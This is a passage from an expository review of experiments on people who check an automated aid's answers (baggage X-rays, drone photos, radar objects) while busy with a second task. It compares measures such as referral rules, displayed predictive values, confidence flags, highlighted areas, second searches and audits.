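A study in which everyone practised the review task alone first would find less than half of the true loss. If experience had added 18 points instead of 10, the study would find no loss at all. Averaging the two orders gives the right answer here because experience helps equally with one task and with two. Research on part-task training suggests that this is often untrue, since practising one task alone may improve performance on that task more than on the combination. The order would then still affect the average.

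### A sounder comparison

Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by having everyone practise the review alone, the second task alone and both together until their scores level off. The test then has three kinds of block, one for each task alone and one for both together. The three kinds can come in six orders, so the experimenters should assign equal numbers of people to each order.

The review blocks need the same base rate and the same numbers of misses and false alarms by the aid. Reviewers might remember individual images, so the experimenters should use two matched sets and swap them between people, so that each image appears equally often with and without the second task. Reviewers should have to press a button to see each image, as in the drone experiments, so that the computer logs every check. They should get no feedback after individual answers, because feedback would reveal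 the errors they had missed. After each review block, they should estimate how often the aid was right overall, for alarms, and for clearances.

The estimates can still carry over from one block to the next. Presenting the aid in each block as a different system would help, though people might assume that the two systems are similar. The experimenters could also compare only each person's first review block, but this takes many more people. If judgements vary by about 9 points between people, as in the insurgent search, detecting a 5-point effect four times out of five would take about 50 people in each group. Comparing two judgements from each person would take just under 30 people in all, if the two judgements correlated at 0.5. A further block in which the aid became less reliable without warning would test whether busy reviewers keep an outdated judgement.

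With scores for each task alone, the experimenters can work out the *dual-task cost*, the loss in performance as a share of performance on the task alone:

dual-task cost = (score alone − score with the other task) / score alone

A reviewer who catches 90% of the aid's errors when reviewing is the only task and 72% with a second task has lost 18 percentage points, a relative drop of 20%. If the experimenters had used the 80% from the reviewer's first block as the baseline, the drop would have been 10%.

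They also need to know how much performance on the second task drops. Suppose this reviewer keeps a drifting circle on target 80% of the time when only steering and 76% of the time when also reviewing images, a relative drop of 5%. Another reviewer might go from catching 90% of the aid's errors to catching 88%, but from 80% to 60% on the steering, relative drops of about 2% and 25%. Judged by the review scores alone, the second reviewer would seem to have coped almost perfectly, even though their steering got worse by much more than the first reviewer's.

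The log of checks would then show how the first reviewer lost the 18 points. They might have checked only 80% of the images, chosen without regard to whether the aid was wrong, and caught 90% of the errors in those, or 72% of all errors. Or they might have checked every image but caught only 72% of the errors. Suppose the aid is 75% reliable and the reviewer never faults a correct answer. With only the review task to do, they catch 90% of the errors and so judge the aid to be 77.5% reliable on average. Poorer checks raise this to 82%. Skipped checks also raise it to 82% if the reviewer assumes the unchecked answers were right, but leave it at 77.5% if the reviewer ignores them. A 20% drop in errors caught therefore shifts the judgement by at most 4.5 points, so an experiment large enough to detect the drop could easily miss the change in judgement.

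## Arranging review work for people who have other tasks

An employer who can't remove the second task can still change the review. The software can send the reviewer fewer images or show which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and other staff can search the flagged bags or audit the software. The table shows which of these measures researchers have tested on people with two tasks.

| Measure | How it could help a busy reviewer | Second task in the main experiments? |
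|---|---|---|
| Referring only some cases | Leaves enough time for the remaining checks | No, except with a robot that requested help |
| Showing how often the aid's answers are right | Shows which checks to skip, and gives the reviewer a reliability figure | Yes |
| Flagging low-confidence answers | Shows which images to check first | No |
| Highlighting the suspicious area | Makes each check shorter | No |
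| Sending every alarm to a second search | Takes the decision about alarms away from the reviewer | No, and the search itself is untested |
| Planted images and audits | Measure the aid's reliability without relying on the reviewer's checks | No |

### Sending the reviewer fewer cases

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* describes software that classifies most of a batch itself and refers the rest to a person. It chooses the referrals in four steps:

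1. Estimate the chance that each case is a target.
2. For each case, calculate the expected cost of errors if the software decides and if the person decides. The person's expected cost rises with the number of cases they have.
3. Subtract the person's cost from the software's. The result, the *referral index*, is the expected saving from referring that case. For a given number of referrals, choose the cases with the highest indices.
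4. Repeat this for every number of referrals the person could handle, and choose the number with the largest total saving.

The researchers first had to measure how load affects people's accuracy. Participants clicked on objects on a simulated radar screen to see their speed, altitude and other details, then followed a decision tree to classify each one as hostile or not. They did 24 two-minute rounds, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in each. When time ran out, the software classified any remaining objects at random.

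Someone who follows the tree correctly detects 87% of hostile objects and wrongly reports 4.6% of the others. The researchers compared participants' results with a simple model in which each object takes 12 seconds, so people finish ten and leave the rest to chance. The model implies these rates:

| Objects in two minutes | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 5% |
| 9 | 87% | 5% |
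| 12 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 75% | 20% |

The measured rates were within 10 percentage points of the model's, which is a loose fit because the model's hit rate falls by only 12 points between the lightest and heaviest loads. The analysis also excluded 10 of the 28 participants because they had classified fewer than 55% of their objects. They probably coped worst, so the results from the remaining 18 may understate the harm of a heavy load.

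In a second experiment, people lost 12 points for each hostile object they missed and 8 for each false alarm. The table applies these penalties to three objects, using the model's rates for the person.

| Chance that the object is hostile | Expected cost if the software decides | If a person with up to 10 objects decides | If a person with 15 objects decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
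| 40% | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The software should refer the 40% object to the person at either workload, and the 5% object only if the person has time. It should never refer the 95% object, because even an unhurried person misses 13% of hostile objects.

The analysis of the second experiment covers 14 people, each of whom did 12 rounds with this rule and 12 in which the software referred seven of the 30 objects at random. With the rule, the software rarely referred more than nine. The cost of errors was significantly lower with the rule (*p* < .001), and in computer simulations with other settings the rule reduced that cost by at least 15%.

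Random referral is an easy baseline to beat because it ignores the software's information about each object. In the simulations, a simpler version of the rule that always referred the same number of cases, but still chose the most valuable, did almost as well as the full version. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing which cases to refer rather than adjusting how many.

In these experiments, a higher load meant more objects of the same kind. For a reviewer who also answers a radio, the employer would have to measure hit and false alarm rates at several levels of radio traffic. The calculation would stay the same, but the software would need a measure of how busy the reviewer was.

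Referral could also distort a reviewer's judgement of the aid's reliability if the reviewer saw its provisional answers. Suppose an aid classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and refers the 20 with the lowest confidence scores, including 12 it classified correctly. A reviewer who sees only those 20 would judge the aid 60% reliable.

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) studied a similar decision in people with a second task, though the work did not involve classifying images. Eleven students tracked a moving ball with a mouse while supervising a robot that collected goods from shelves. The robot could either try to collect an item or request help, and the student could interrupt an attempt. A successful attempt earned 3 points, a failed one lost 4, a request for help earned 1 and an interruption earned nothing.

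When something blocked the direct path to an item, the robot succeeded 75% of the time, and an uninterrupted attempt was worth 1.25 points on average, slightly more than a request for help. But requesting help was worth more if the student would interrupt more than 20% of such attempts. Mangalindan and Srivastava therefore built a model that predicted interruptions from the student's trust and performance on the tracking task, and used it to decide when the robot should request help. In a follow-up experiment, this policy did better than a baseline for most participants.

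Their model also suggests that people generally tracked the ball slightly better when the robot requested help. The robot stayed still until they took over, so they could finish tracking first. Image reviewers might benefit in the same way if a referred image stayed on the screen until they were free.

### Showing how often the aid is right

Schuler reanalysed Du and colleagues' drone experiment, in which everyone tracked a circle as well as reviewing photographs. One group of 20 students saw each aid's overall reliability, a second saw its hit and correct rejection rates, and a third saw its positive and negative predictive values. For the poorer aid, overall reliability was 74%, the hit and correct rejection rates were 87% and 69%, and the predictive values were 54% for alarms and 92% for "clear" answers. The table shows results from the second half of the trials.

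| Figures shown | "Clear" answers checked, poorer aid | "Clear" answers checked, better aid | Total score, poorer aid | Total score, better aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 49% | 18% | 265 | 297 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 64% | 40% | 256 | 285 |
| Predictive values | 14% | 11% | 278 | 309 |

Students who saw predictive values checked far fewer "clear" answers and had the highest scores. They still checked 74% of the poorer aid's alarms, so they were not simply checking less of everything. When that aid gave no alarm, they were right on 94% of trials, compared with 92% and 95% in the other groups. They used the time they saved to do better on the tracking task.

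The checking rule requires predictive values. To calculate them from a hit rate and a correct rejection rate, a reviewer must also know how common threats are. These students had to guess that. Among the 20 students who saw those two rates, the number who checked nearly every "clear" answer rose from 6 to 11 with the poorer aid.

Schuler then ran an experiment with 78 students and an aid whose alarms were right 67% of the time and whose "clear" answers were right 75% of the time. One group saw these values as percentages, another saw them as frequencies and a third saw no figures. By the last 25 trials, each group was checking 40% to 43% of alarms. The percentage group checked 42% of "clear" answers, the frequency group 41% and the group without figures 53%, but the overall difference between the groups was not significant.

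Figures may have mattered less here because students learned after every trial whether the aid had been right. Schuler concludes that students who saw figures adjusted slightly faster, while the others caught up through experience. A baggage screener who gets no feedback on cleared bags can't catch up this way, so figures might be more useful at a checkpoint. The comparison is imperfect because the group without figures came from Schuler's earlier experiment.

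An employer who displays predictive values has to keep them up to date, because they depend on how common targets are. If the share of bags with a weapon in the 1,000-bag example fell from 20% to 2%, the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 37% to about 5%.

Everyone in both experiments had two tasks, so the results show that predictive values can help busy people, but not whether the benefit is greater for them than for people who only review.

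### Flagging uncertain answers

A confidence flag describes a single answer, unlike a predictive value, which is an average over many cases. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested flags on 130 people recruited online. Participants had 18 seconds to correct the aid's labels on a grid of 15 animal pictures. A green border marked confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border marked lower confidence. Each grid had five errors, all with yellow borders.

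Checking all 15 pictures would leave 1.2 seconds for each, while checking only the five errors would leave 3.6 seconds for each. Some participants concentrated on the pictures with yellow borders. Others noticed that only those pictures had errors but still checked the rest because they didn't trust the aid. A flag therefore saves time only for reviewers willing to leave some answers unchecked.

For half of the participants, the aid's errors were mislabelled cats and dogs, the animals it was supposed to recognise. For the rest, the errors were animals it had no category for, such as squirrels. The second group reported understanding the aid better and corrected its errors slightly faster (9.1 against 9.6 seconds), but they corrected fewer of them (4.25 against 4.57 of five). Harris and colleagues suggest that this group may have become complacent, but warn that such a small difference could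 be spurious.

The experiment had no condition without flags, so it can't show how much the flags helped. The flags were also unrealistically accurate. If one error in five had a green border, a reviewer who checked only answers with yellow borders would miss at least 20% of the errors. Without feedback, that reviewer couldn't learn that green answers were sometimes wrong.

### Showing where to look

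An aid can also mark the part of the image that led to its answer, as the baggage aid did with its red frame. This is a simple form of *explainable AI*. The mark might lengthen a check by giving the reviewer more to look at, or shorten it by narrowing the search.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested this with pictures of moulds containing 81 chocolate bars. Participants had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. They always knew whether the aid had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the trials a red box also marked the supposed fault. Each of the two experiments had 30 participants and no second task. The table shows the results of the second experiment, in which every fault was a hard-to-see fracture.

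| Aid's answer | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes | Response time without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", box on the fault | 33% | 2% | 3.2 s → 1.2 s |
| "Faulty", box in the wrong place | 29% | 54% | 3.1 s → 2.9 s |
| "Faulty", but no fault | 10% | 7% | 4.1 s → 3.1 s |
| "Okay", but a fault was present | 43% | 51% | 3.2 s → 3.0 s |
| "Okay", and no fault | 3% | 2% | 3.7 s → 3.5 s |

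The boxes shortened the average response from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The only sign of added viewing time came in the first experiment, where people took about 0.13 seconds longer when the box was in the wrong place, but the difference was not significant.

Correctly placed boxes almost eliminated errors, but misplaced ones nearly doubled them. People who found nothing wrong inside the box often decided the mould was fine, even though the aid had correctly classified it as faulty. Eye tracking showed that they searched the rest of the mould for less time (1.6 seconds against 2.6) and looked at the actual fault in only 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without boxes.

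Boxes can be worthwhile even if some are misplaced. On the moulds that the aid correctly called faulty, a well-placed box reduced errors by 31 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 25. If these effects stayed the same as more boxes were misplaced, the boxes would help until about 55% of them were misplaced. But people would probably treat the boxes differently if they were often wrong.

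A busy reviewer could spend the two seconds saved by a well-placed box on the other task. But they might also be more likely than these participants to stop searching after looking inside a misplaced box. An experiment with a second task would have to measure both effects.

### Sending alarms to a second search

Airport screeners aren't always convinced when an automated aid puts a red frame around a possible explosive in an X-ray image. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested 100 professional screeners and analysed the data of 98. The screeners had 15 seconds to judge each image. Two of the three groups had such an aid, one with electronic devices in separate trays and the other with the devices inside bags. All the explosives were hidden inside electronic devices. The aid flagged 12 of the 16 images with explosives,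 but also 34 harmless images.

| Screeners' response | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms ignored | 42% | 54% |
| Explosives missed when the aid gave no alarm | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms accepted | 13% | 8% |

With devices in bags, these rates imply that screeners found about 39% of the explosives, although the aid had flagged 75%. Only about one alarm in four was correct, which may have led screeners to dismiss correct ones. Huegli and colleagues had told the screeners the aid's hit and false alarm rates, the kind of information that the students in Du and colleagues' study used least well.

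Huegli and colleagues recommend that staff search every flagged bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive, whatever the screener thinks of the image. If these checks found every explosive in the flagged bags, the share of explosives detected would rise from 39% to about 80%. Staff would have to check all 46 flagged bags, instead of the eight or so whose alarms the screeners accepted. The 38 or so extra checks would find between six and seven more explosives.

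At a real checkpoint, explosives are so rare that nearly all the additional searches would find nothing. Huegli and colleagues report that aids of this type raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of images, so staff would have to search 60 to 200 of every 1,000 harmless bags. If screeners also had to do these searches, they would have another task competing with the review.

A separate search team would let the screener concentrate on the bags without alarms. That could matter most where devices stay in bags, since screeners there missed 82% of the explosives that the aid had missed. But the experiment tested neither a second search nor a second task, so it can't show whether screeners would spend the extra time on bags without alarms.

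### Measuring reliability without the reviewer's checks

Second searches give feedback only on alarms. For the bags that the aid cleared, the employer needs cases with known answers.

Airports already use such cases to measure screeners' performance. Huegli and colleagues describe *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray system inserts stored images of weapons and other prohibited items into images of real bags. Together with covert tests using simulated items, this raises the share of bags that appear to contain a prohibited item to about 2–4%. Because the system records which images it has altered, it can alert screeners when they miss an inserted item. Like training with an aid that fails, this shows people errors they might never discover themselves, but it can continue throughout the job.

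Planted images can also test the aid, provided it processes them as it would a real bag. If the aid flags 75 of 100 planted weapons, its estimated hit rate is 75%, with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. At a planting rate of 3%, it would take about 3,300 bags to include 100 planted weapons. If the planted weapons don't resemble real ones, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many are planted.

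Planted images make weapons more common, so they do not directly measure how often an alarm is right at work. Suppose real weapons are almost unknown, the planting rate is 3%, and the aid is right on 70% of bags with a weapon and 70% of bags without one. About 7% of alarms would then be correct, nearly all of them on planted images. A screener who counted these correct alarms would overestimate the chance that an alarm meant a real weapon.

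In an *audit*, someone with enough time examines a random sample of real cases and compares the results with the aid's answers. If the aid is 90% reliable and the auditor checks 100 cases without error, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

About 95% of such audits would give a figure between 84% and 96%. Halving the standard error to 1.5 points would take 400 cases.

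An audit of 100 cases can detect a large fall in reliability but often misses a small one. Suppose the employer investigates whenever the aid gets 84 or fewer right. The chance of an investigation is about 4% if the aid is still 90% reliable, 43% if its reliability has fallen to 85%, and 87% if it has fallen to 80%.

A single sample also gives a less precise estimate of the reliability of alarms than of overall reliability. In the 1,000-bag example, a random sample of 100 bags would include about 38 alarms, and the standard error for the share of alarms that are correct would be nearly 8 percentage points. Sampling 100 alarms and 100 clearances separately would reduce that error to about 5 points, and the standard error for clearances would be 3 points.

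When targets are very rare, even a large audit may contain none. The auditor can then estimate the false alarm rate from harmless bags, but needs planted images to estimate the hit rate. With both rates and a reasonable estimate of how common real targets are, an employer can calculate the predictive values and show them to reviewers.

The ship experiments suggest that reviewers may not fully accept the figures. The employer can still use an audit to decide which answers need checking, even if the reviewers' own judgements don't change.
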